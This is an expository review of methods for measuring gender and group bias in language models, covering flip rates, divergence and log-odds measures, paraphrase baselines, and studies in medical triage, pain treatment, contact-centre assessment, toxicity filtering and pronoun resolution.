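Young and Matthews followed *EQUITRIAGE* with a study of pain treatment in November 2026, in which they addressed the problem of noise. They gave 17 models six cases of their own, and gave most of these models another 50 cases written by a clinician. Counting variations such as reasoning switched on or off, they tested 24 configurations. The models rated pain from 0 to 10 and chose treatment for patients of four races and two sexes.

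The pain ratings did not differ consistently between women and men. None of the 1,386 comparisons between a white man and another kind of patient was significant after correction for the number of tests across the whole study. On the clinician's 50 cases, the largest average difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. The choice of model mattered far more. For the same white male patient, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose 6% of the time and another 93%.

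Reasoning also had a different effect than in the triage study. With its built-in reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain about a third of a point higher and offered opioids less often, but for all kinds of patients. The two results don't contradict each other, because built-in reasoning differs from an instruction to think step by step and this model is newer.

The pain study also doesn't rule out a bias like DeepSeek-V3.1's. If all of that model's changes were by one level, it rated women as less urgent by an average of 0.04 of a level. A similar shift would be well within the quarter of a point that the pain study couldn't exclude. In addition, more than half of the configurations that answered the clinician's cases offered opioids to at least 95% of white men, so they had little room to offer them more often to anyone else.

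The newest model in the panel, Beam, came out in October 2026, but most of the others are small or older models. None of these studies tests the most capable models of late 2026.

### A comparison with doctors

Doctors may also change their judgement when a description changes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten physicians with five older models, including GPT-4o, using the same three questions and the same kinds of edits to gender and tone as MedPerturb. They took the majority view of three physicians on the original text as the right answer.

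The study concludes that the models were more sensitive to gender and tone than the physicians were. But for GPT-4o and two other models, tone mattered more than gender. GPT-4o's accuracy was 91.7% on the original texts and fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient used more colourful language. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by more than 12 points after every kind of edit, including changes to gender. This suggests that the model reacted to rewriting in general, which a paraphrase baseline would test.

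To exclude edits that might have changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average over the four edits. Filtering this way is a reasonable way to remove bad edits, but it makes the comparison with physicians unfair because it keeps the cases on which the physicians were stable and applies no such filter to the models.

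### The same test in a contact centre

Similar flip rates appear outside medicine. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 language models assess customer service workers using 3,000 real call transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. Such assessments can affect pay and promotion.

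The study varied 13 characteristics of the worker, the context and the style of speech. The models' average flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. When only gender changed, the flip rate averaged 6.8% across the 18 models.

| What changed | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Worker's gender (name and pronouns) | 6.8% |
| Worker's ethnicity, name only | 6.0% |
| Worker's ethnicity, name and manner of speaking | 9.7% |
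| Formality of the worker's language | 7.1% |

The gender figure is hard to interpret on its own. One of the study's examples replaces "Michael" with "Priya", which changes the apparent ethnicity as well as the gender. Changing only the name to suggest another ethnicity changed nearly as many answers, and so did making the worker's language more or less formal. The change of gender may therefore have added little to the effect of a new name or new wording.

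Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measure only how often the answers changed, not whether either gender did better. Instructions to be fair reduced the inconsistency only modestly. Information about a worker's past performance had a larger effect than gender, with flip rates of up to 16.4%.

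## Can a model be biased without changing its answer?

A language model computes a probability for each possible answer before it gives one. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for a man's loan application and 0.85 for an identical one from a woman. If it always chooses the more probable answer, both applicants get a yes, and the flip rate doesn't reflect the difference. A flip occurs only when swapping the gender moves the probability across the decision threshold, which is usually 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

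The toxicity classifier that Garg and colleagues tested had larger differences of this kind. It rated "Some people are Muslim" 46% likely to be toxic and "Some people are Christian" 4%. A filter that removes comments rated above 50% would leave both online, but one with a 40% threshold would remove only the first.

### Three ways to measure the shift

The simplest measure is the score difference, |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f is now the model's probability rather than a mark for a right or wrong answer. Garg and colleagues average it over all the swapped copies of a text and then over all texts. Their classifier's average was 0.14 on short, harmless comments.

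The other two measures compare the whole set of answer probabilities. Let P(k) be the probability of answer k for the original text and Q(k) its probability for the swapped text. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log₂( P(k) / Q(k) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the old probabilities to the new ones, weighted by the old ones. It is zero if the probabilities didn't change and has no upper limit. Its value also depends on which text is treated as the original.

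The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each set of probabilities with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It is the same in either order and ranges from 0 to 1.

For the loan applications, the score difference is 0.10. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.15), or 0.073. In the opposite order it is 0.101. The average probabilities are 0.90 for yes and 0.10 for no, which gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.021.

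The table also includes two shifts that change the answer. Its last column shows the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when the probability p is 0.5. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94.

| Probability of "yes" | Answer changes | Score difference | KL | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.10 | 0.073 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
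| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.007 | −0.40 |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | −0.08 |

The flip rate includes the two smaller shifts but not the largest. The divergences are higher in the first row than in the second because the chance of a refusal triples from 5% to 15%. For small shifts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the score difference, so moderate effects look small, as they do with ΔI.

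### Professor or nurse?

Yang and colleagues found a consistent gender effect that changed hardly any answers. They used 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They asked the language model Qwen3-32B which of the two jobs each person had, and recorded the log-odds of "professor". They then repeated this with a gender-swapped copy of each biography and with a paraphrase of matched length.

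| Measure | Gender swap compared with paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | +0.7 points |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | +0.005 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | +0.022 |
| Regression coefficient, in log-odds | −0.485 |

The extra flips amount to about 31 biographies. They are statistically significant, but someone who saw only the flip rate might conclude that the model was practically unbiased.

The regression coefficient shows the direction of the effect as well as its size. For each biography i, let Δᵢ be the log-odds of "professor" after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. Let dᵢ be +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. The regression fits

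Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ stands for all other influences. With this coding, the estimate of β is the average of dᵢΔᵢ. Suppose one swap to a woman lowers the log-odds by 0.6 and one swap to a man raises them by 0.4. The two products are −0.6 and −0.4, so β is −0.5. Random changes tend to average out. Any shift that paraphrasing causes in all biographies cancels too, because half of the swaps go in each direction.

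A β of −0.485 means that changing the person in a text from a man to a woman multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.62. If the probability were 50% for the man, it would fall to 38% for the woman.

But the model's log-odds were rarely close to zero. Their standard deviation was about 15 to 20, and log-odds of 15 mean odds of 3.3 million to 1. The swap would reduce those odds to 2 million to 1, and the answer would still be "professor". A shift of half a unit can change the answer only if the log-odds are within half a unit of zero. If they followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 17, about 1% of answers would flip, which is close to what Yang and colleagues observed.

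The divergences are also almost zero for such confident answers, because the probabilities hardly move. They are slightly larger for the gender swap than for the paraphrase, so that difference probably comes from the few biographies near the threshold. The regression is more sensitive because it uses log-odds, which give confident answers full weight, but much of what it measures is differences between two nearly certain predictions.

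Like the direction ratio in the triage study, β shows which gender the model favours. Opposite effects cancel out in β but not in the divergences, so both are worth reporting.

### Which measures detect a moderate effect?

Yang and colleagues also compared the measures' statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. They included two measures that, like the flip rate, use only the answers. Let p_ab be the share of texts with answer a before the edit and b after it, where 1 is yes and 0 is no. Let p_a be the overall share of answer a before the edit and q_b the overall share of answer b after it. Mutual information measures how well one answer predicts the other:

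MI = Σ p_ab log₂( p_ab / (p_a q_b) )

The phi coefficient is the correlation between the two answers:

φ = (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(p₁p₀q₁q₀)

It is 1 if the answers always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the edit always reverses them.

The flip rate and φ are both unreliable when nearly all answers are the same. In the re-analysis of MedPerturb, the smaller Llama model answered "yes" to the resources question for 99 of 100 patients. The flip rates after removing gender and after paraphrasing differed by one answer, but φ differed by 1.00. The published figures are consistent with removing gender changing no answers, which gives a φ of 1, and paraphrasing changing the only "no" to a "yes". The paraphrased answers would then all be the same, leaving φ undefined, and the software apparently recorded it as 0.

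To compare statistical power, Yang and colleagues ran a simulation with a known effect size. They started from the two Llama models' actual log-odds for the 100 patients, then added random noise to represent a paraphrase, or noise plus a further random shift to represent a targeted edit. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

Tests based on divergences reliably detected moderate shifts in the smaller model when it was asked whether the patient should see a doctor. Tests based on flip rate, mutual information and φ detected them only about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate expected with no effect. On the resources question, the tests based on mutual information and φ never detected a shift of any size, while the divergence tests still worked. More false alarms don't explain the divergence tests' success, since the false-alarm rate averaged 4.3% across all the tests.

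The simulation probably exaggerates the difference, because it calculates the divergences from exact probabilities but the other measures from yes-or-no answers drawn at random from those probabilities. If a text and its gender-swapped version both have a 95% chance of "yes", their random answers still disagree 9.5% of the time. An audit that uses the model's most probable answer avoids this noise.

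The advantage also appeared in real data. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, Qwen3-8B's excess flip rate of 0.3 points was not significant (p = 0.093), while the p-value for the Jensen-Shannon divergence was about 0.00002. But a more sensitive measure doesn't always find more bias. On the MedQA exam questions, the smaller model's average divergence was 0.101 after a gender swap and 0.096 after a paraphrase, a difference that chance could easily explain.

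### When does a small shift affect anyone?

If software uses only the model's top answer and the model is confident, a small shift in its scores may never affect a decision. The shift matters more if the software ranks people by score or if many cases lie near the threshold.

In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) measured both probabilities and top answers in six "decision models", language models built to return a probability for each option that software can act on. Havinga used the 70 DiscrimEval scenarios, in which "yes" favours the person, for example by granting a loan or a visa. Varying the person's age and race gave 3,150 male-female pairs.

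Five of the six models significantly favoured women, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. This raised the average probability of "yes" by at most 1.5 percentage points. Swapping the gender changed 1.1% to 3.5% of top answers. For Jev, the only closed model, some of these changes were noise, because repeating identical requests changed 1.4% of its answers.

These shifts are smaller than those Yang and colleagues measured on the same scenarios, which they couldn't distinguish from the effect of a paraphrase. Havinga could detect the smaller shifts by averaging signed differences over 45 combinations of age and race per scenario. But Havinga's test compares the average shift with zero rather than with the effect of a paraphrase, so it doesn't show whether gender or wording caused the shift.

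Jev's maker suggests acting only on sufficiently confident answers. Its example setting corresponds to a probability of at least 75% for a yes-or-no question. Across all six models, only one of the changed pairs had both answers above 75%. This rule would therefore prevent nearly all reversals, but a swap could still push one person's answer below 75% and send only that person's case to a human reviewer.

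Choosing the top answer can also magnify a small preference, because a model that slightly favours one answer every time will always give that answer. Havinga asked the models who had written a child's phrase that gave no hint of gender. One model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named one or the other.

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) measure fairness by the average score difference, which they apply to race in tables of medical and criminal records. In one experiment, they adjusted the internal activations of a model that predicts urinary tract infections in children. The average difference fell by 0.021, but no predicted label changed. A flip rate would have shown no improvement, and the adjustment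 would have mattered in practice only to someone who used the probabilities themselves.

### When the probabilities are missing or hard to interpret

Users can't see the probabilities of many closed models. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Anthropic has never provided them, and explains that they would make it easier for competitors to train a model on another model's outputs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't allow it either, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Google's 3.X models no longer return them, according to a reply to J_Kvt's question in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.

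If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final word is of limited use, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. The share of complete runs that end in each answer is more informative, but estimating it takes many runs. For a single text, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 85% requires about 140 runs of each version. Ten runs per version often reveal no difference. When Yang and colleagues tried this with gender swaps on the larger Llama model, only 7 to 21 of the 100 patient texts, depending on the question, produced at least one answer that differed from the rest in 20 runs. Averaging over many texts reduces the number of runs needed for each if the effect mostly goes in one direction.

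Open-ended text has no short list of answers whose probabilities one could compare. *Guilt by Association* (2026) measured shifts in the log-odds of gendered words only in base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Instruction-trained models gave those words almost no probability at the position where the study measured them.

Another option is to compare the probabilities of every possible next word at each position in a response. Demir and colleagues did this in one of their training methods, averaging the Jensen-Shannon divergence over all positions. But this method also penalises harmless differences, such as the correct change from "she can call tomorrow" to "he can call tomorrow" when the patient is changed from female to male.

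An alternative method uses a reward model, a program that scores the quality of responses. The method swaps the gendered words in one response so that both responses refer to the same person, then scores both as answers to the same prompt. This allows the wording to differ, but it can't detect a difference in advice if both responses get the same score.

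## When is a consistent model still unfair, and when is an inconsistent one right?

A program that puts every emergency patient at the top urgency level never changes its answer when the patient's gender changes. Its flip rate, I_across and ΔI are all zero, and it is useless for triage. Gemini-3-Flash came close to this when prompted to reason step by step, and *EQUITRIAGE* treats the model's flip rate under that prompt as uninformative.

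A high flip rate can be just as misleading, because for some texts the right answer depends on gender.

### Equally wrong for everyone

Garg and colleagues built a "blind" version of their toxicity classifier, which replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. The original classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The blind version rated both 61%, so a filter with a 50% threshold would now remove two harmless sentences instead of one. The flip rate, ΔI and the accuracy gap don't detect an error that is the same in both versions of a text, so a tester has to report plain accuracy as well.

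An error that a model makes regardless of the patient's gender can still hurt one group more. Lupus, an autoimmune disease, is much more common in women than in men. Suppose 90 of 100 lupus patients are women, and a model misses half the cases in each gender. It misses 45 women and 5 men, even though swapping the gender in any of these cases would not change its prediction.

### What swapped texts leave out

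Swapping gendered words doesn't change how the rest of a text is written. If doctors describe women's symptoms more vaguely than men's, a model may do worse on real descriptions of women. A swap can't reveal this, because both versions of each description are equally vague. Counter-GAP uses equal numbers of masculine and feminine originals, so its test includes both kinds of text, but each comparison is still between versions of the same text.

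The blind classifier shows that this matters in practice. Garg and colleagues compared how often it was right about real comments that mention different identity terms, and averaged the differences over all pairs of terms.

| Classifier | Average change when terms are swapped | Difference between groups, harmless comments | Difference between groups, abusive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 8.4 points | 8.2 points |
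| Blind | 0 | 3.9 points | 11.4 points |

The first column covers short, harmless comments. Blinding made the classifier perfectly consistent and its treatment of harmless comments more equal, but it made its protection against abuse less equal. Someone who measured only the swaps would have missed that last change.

Detecting this kind of harm requires comparing the model's accuracy on real texts about each group. That comparison has the same problem as GAP, where the passages about women were harder for reasons unrelated to the model, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

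### One clean test is weak evidence

The Winogender and Counter-GAP papers both state that their tests cannot prove a model is unbiased. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend using several different tests before reaching a conclusion.

Different bias tests can disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compared two popular sets of sentence pairs, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both measure how often a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite. Across a group of older models, including some modified to reduce bias, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.33, which could easily be chance. Correcting faulty sentences raised it to 0.45.

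The remaining disagreement came partly from differences in content. StereoSet's gender items are mostly about personality, while those in CrowS-Pairs are mostly about behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar balanced the two sets across such categories, the correlation rose to 0.67. A model can therefore score well on one set because that set hardly covers the stereotypes the model has learned.

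Blinding had a similar weakness. The blind classifier's predictions didn't change when one listed identity term was swapped for another, so a tester who used only those terms would have reported perfect fairness. For terms that weren't on the training list, its predictions changed by 0.090 on average, compared with 0.091 for the ordinary classifier.

### When the answer should change

*EQUITRIAGE* excluded 4,577 visits related to pregnancy and childbirth before choosing its sample, and it left the 22 sex-specific cases unpaired. These are the easy cases. A 25-year-old woman with sudden pain in her lower abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal and can't occur in a man, so a model could be right to treat her as more urgent than a man with the same complaint.

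*EQUITRIAGE* kept abdominal pain in the test, although rating a woman with this symptom as more urgent than a man could be justified. But DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.4 times as often as it rated the man as less urgent.

Paraphrase baselines don't show whether a model's predictions should change with gender. Yang and colleagues point out that their method tests only whether a model is especially sensitive to gender, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

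Garg and colleagues call a pair of texts asymmetric counterfactuals when the original and the swapped version should get different ratings. They expected such pairs to be more common among abusive comments than harmless ones. If a comment is abusive only because it attacks a particular group, replacing that group's name with another's will often make it harmless, so the classifier's rating should change. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it mentions. They therefore measured abusive and harmless comments separately and relied mainly on the harmless ones.

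They acknowledge that their rule is imperfect. A harmless comment that mentions "black power" may become abusive when the swap changes the phrase to "white power". They also used template sentences such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE", in which the adjective alone determines the right answer.

Forcing a model to be consistent on asymmetric pairs makes it worse at detecting abuse. One of their training methods penalises the classifier for any difference between its scores for a comment and for the gender-swapped copy. The most heavily penalised version missed 83 abusive comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterparts. It caught only 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed, and none of those had asymmetric counterparts.

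Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't solve the problem. The average change on abusive comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to represent the identity terms almost identically and could no longer distinguish them even where it should.

A careless method can create asymmetric pairs. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) swaps several identity terms at once and sometimes substitutes opposites for words that influenced the classifier. For example, "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman". A tone classifier should change its prediction here, but Lohia's method would count the change as unfairness.

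### Deciding beforehand which texts to exclude

A tester should decide which texts to exclude before seeing any of the model's answers. Otherwise, they may be tempted to find a medical reason for each changed answer and drop the case, which would remove evidence of real bias along with the bad pairs.

The existing tests suggest several ways to decide which pairs to keep. A list of excluded complaints is quick and easy for others to check, but it would miss the ectopic pregnancy, or a swapped man whose medication includes a contraceptive pill. Going by the correct label, as Garg and colleagues did, also takes little effort but only works if asymmetric pairs mostly share one label. The most reliable method is to have people answer both versions without seeing the model's answers, and to keep the pair only if their answers agree. Winogender and Counter-GAP both used this method. For medical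 cases the readers would have to be doctors, and their own biases could affect which pairs are kept.

A tester who knows the right answer for each version can keep the pair even when those answers differ, because inconsistency compares whether the model is right on each version. For example, a pregnancy test may be appropriate for the woman with abdominal pain but not for the man.

| Model recommends a pregnancy test for | Flip rate | Inconsistency |
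|---|---|---|
| The woman only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

When swapping the gender changes the correct answer, only a model that changes its prediction can be right on both versions, but the flip rate penalises it for that change. One version may still be harder than the other.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) directly test whether models recognise differences that matter, such as the US military draft applying only to men. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences.

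Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats both groups the same. Let N be the number of questions in the first half and A the number of those that the model gets right. Let D be the number of questions in the second half on which it wrongly singles out a group. Then

difference awareness = A / N

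contextual awareness = A / (A + D)

A model that always treats groups the same scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness. A model that guesses scores a third on both.

Of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b did best on two older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. They rarely scored above 0.75 on the study's new measures. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied it when told to be fair.

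These scores combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, and the questions don't cover medicine. Half of the sets depend on value judgements, such as which of two insults does more harm, so a low score on those sets may reflect a disagreement about values.

### More than two pronouns

Most swap tests compare only "he" and "she", but Winogender also includes a neutral "they". Of the 2018 systems, the rule-based one linked "they" to the occupation in 1% of sentences, the statistical one in 50% and the neural one in 36%, all well below their figures for "he" and "she". The systems often linked "they" to nobody. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that the systems may have read "they" as plural, in which case the low figures would reflect an inability to handle the word rather than a stereotype about the person.

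WinoPron, the corrected and enlarged set of templates, adds "xe", a newly coined gender-neutral pronoun. Under its pronoun consistency score, a template counts only if the model is right with all four pronouns. In one template, the counselor informs the patient that "his", "her", "their" or "xyr" qualifications were in psychology, and the model must pick the right person each time. A model that guesses between the two people has a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴) of being right all four times.

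A second score, disambiguation consistency, uses pairs of sentences with the same pronoun but different endings, so that the pronoun refers to the counselor in one version and the patient in the other. The model must get both right, which it would do 25% of the time by guessing.

The results are from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The last two rows are calculated from the design of the test. LingMess is a system built specifically for coreference resolution.

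| Model | Overall score (F1) | Pronoun consistency | Disambiguation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 64.4 | 4.2% | 33.3% |
| SpanBERT-base | 61.6 | 50.0% | 24.3% |
| SpanBERT-large | 70.1 | 60.0% | 41.2% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 89.0 | 55.3% | 51.4% |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 88.8 | 43.9% | 43.3% |
| Guessing | 50 | 6.25% | 25% |
| Always picking the occupation | 50 | 50% | 0% |

Pronoun consistency measures accuracy as well as consistency. If a model gets a template wrong with all four pronouns, the template counts as a failure even though the model treated the pronouns alike. But a model that always picks the occupation scores 50%, eight times the score for guessing, and SpanBERT-base did no better than such a model. Disambiguation consistency reveals this strategy, so the two scores should be used together.

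Gautam and colleagues conclude that SpanBERT-large is more robust to changes of pronoun than the more accurate FLAN-T5-xxl, but their figures for FLAN-T5-xxl are incompatible. Its accuracy averaged 88.3% over the three grammatical forms, so it got about 11.7% of the sentences wrong. Each template produces four sentences, so even if every error fell on a different template, only about 46.8% of the templates would fail, and pronoun consistency would be at least 53%. The published figure is 43.9%.

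The consistency scores for FLAN-T5 must therefore use a stricter rule than the accuracy figures, so 60.0% and 43.9% may not be comparable. Perhaps FLAN-T5 had to be right with several different prompts, while SpanBERT doesn't need prompts.

### Separating bias from inability

A model may fail with "xe" because it associates the pronoun with certain people or because it can't do the task. Gautam and colleagues separate these explanations as follows:

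1. Take each pair of templates that differ only in the ending, and keep those for which the model links the pronoun to one of the two people.
2. Of these, keep the pairs that the model gets completely right with at least one pronoun, since this suggests that it can do the task.
3. Look for other pronouns with which it picks the same person for both endings. If it always picks the counselor, count a positive bias between that pronoun and counselors. If it always picks the patient, count a negative one.
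4. Divide the number of biased pairs by the number that passed the second step.

SpanBERT-base was more biased than SpanBERT-large by this measure. The two models had few biased occupations in common. For the various forms of "he" and "she", both models were biased on 10% to 18% of the occupations for which either was biased. The direction of the bias could also change between forms of the same pronoun. SpanBERT-base had a positive bias between "manager" and "them" but a negative one between "manager" and "their".

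The second step is a weak check because a model has four chances to pass it. A model that guesses gets a pair right with a given pronoun a quarter of the time, so it passes with at least one of the four on 68% of pairs. On those pairs, it would appear biased for any given pronoun 42% of the time, even without any preference. Noise would also produce the small overlaps between models and between grammatical forms.

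WinoPron is a better check because it includes simpler sentences that mention only one person. A model that can't link "xe" to the only person in a sentence has trouble with the word itself. Repeating the procedure with reworded templates would show how many of the remaining failures come from the pronoun.

### Any change, all correct, or an average

Pronoun consistency gets harder to achieve with each pronoun a tester adds. LingMess scored below chance mainly because it almost always failed with "xe", even though it did well with "he" and "she".

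The same is true of the "any flip" rate, which Lohia defines as the share of original texts for which at least one altered copy gets a different prediction. "She is going to church" has three altered copies, because the method can change the gender, the religion or both. Lohia takes a higher rate to mean that a method of making copies has found more unfairness, but each additional copy is also another chance for noise to change a prediction.

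Suppose a model ignores gender, chooses between two answers and is right 90% of the time, independently for each version of a text.

| Versions of each text | Right on all versions | At least one answer differs from the original | Average inconsistency over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% | 18% |
| 8 | 43% | 57% | 18% |
| 16 | 19% | 81% | 18% |

The model is the same in every row. In practice its errors would overlap, so the first two measures would worsen more slowly as versions are added, but they could never improve. These two measures can only be compared between tests, or with a baseline, that use the same number of versions. This also applies to the résumé study by Nghiem and colleagues, which compared the highest and lowest of eight scores.

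An average over pairs avoids this problem but can hide harm to a single group. If a model treats one of four groups differently and the others alike, half of the pairs of groups show a difference. With 16 groups, only an eighth do. The all-or-nothing score is better for measuring how often the model works for everybody.

### Extending ΔI to several groups

Xie and colleagues defined their measures for two genders and left an extension to future work. The following sketch keeps the comparison within groups. Each passage needs two versions per group, with the names exchanged. Let A_gh be the inconsistency between groups g and h, and let W_g and W_h be the inconsistency within each. For each pair of groups,

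ΔI_gh = A_gh − (W_g + W_h) / 2

The overall ΔI is the average over all pairs of groups. With two groups it is the original measure.

As with two genders, the expected value of ΔI_gh is (p_g − p_h)² if the answers are independent, where p_g is the model's chance of being right for group g. The expected overall ΔI is then twice the variance of p_g across groups, with the number of groups minus one as the divisor. It is zero for a model that treats all groups alike, however many groups there are.

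Suppose that in every passage a model is right 90% of the time with "he" and "she", 80% with "they" and 30% with "xe". Comparing only "he" and "she" gives a ΔI of zero. The three pairs that include "xe" give 36%, 36% and 25%, the other two pairs with "they" give 1% each, and the overall ΔI is 16.5%. The separate values show that the problem is mainly with "xe", so a tester should report them too, with a correction for making six comparisons.

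WinoPron can't supply these numbers as it stands, because it refers to people by their roles and has no names to swap. A paraphrase of each template could serve as the second version.

Counter-GAP has a different difficulty, because replacing "he" with "they" would make many of its passages harder or ambiguous. "He" rules out the two women in a passage and leaves two candidates, but "they" could reasonably refer to any of the four people or to several of them. Gautam and colleagues found the same ambiguity when writing their templates. If an advisor and a student meet to discuss "their future", it could be the future of either or of both. Human readers would therefore have to check every new version before a change in the model's answer could count as bias.
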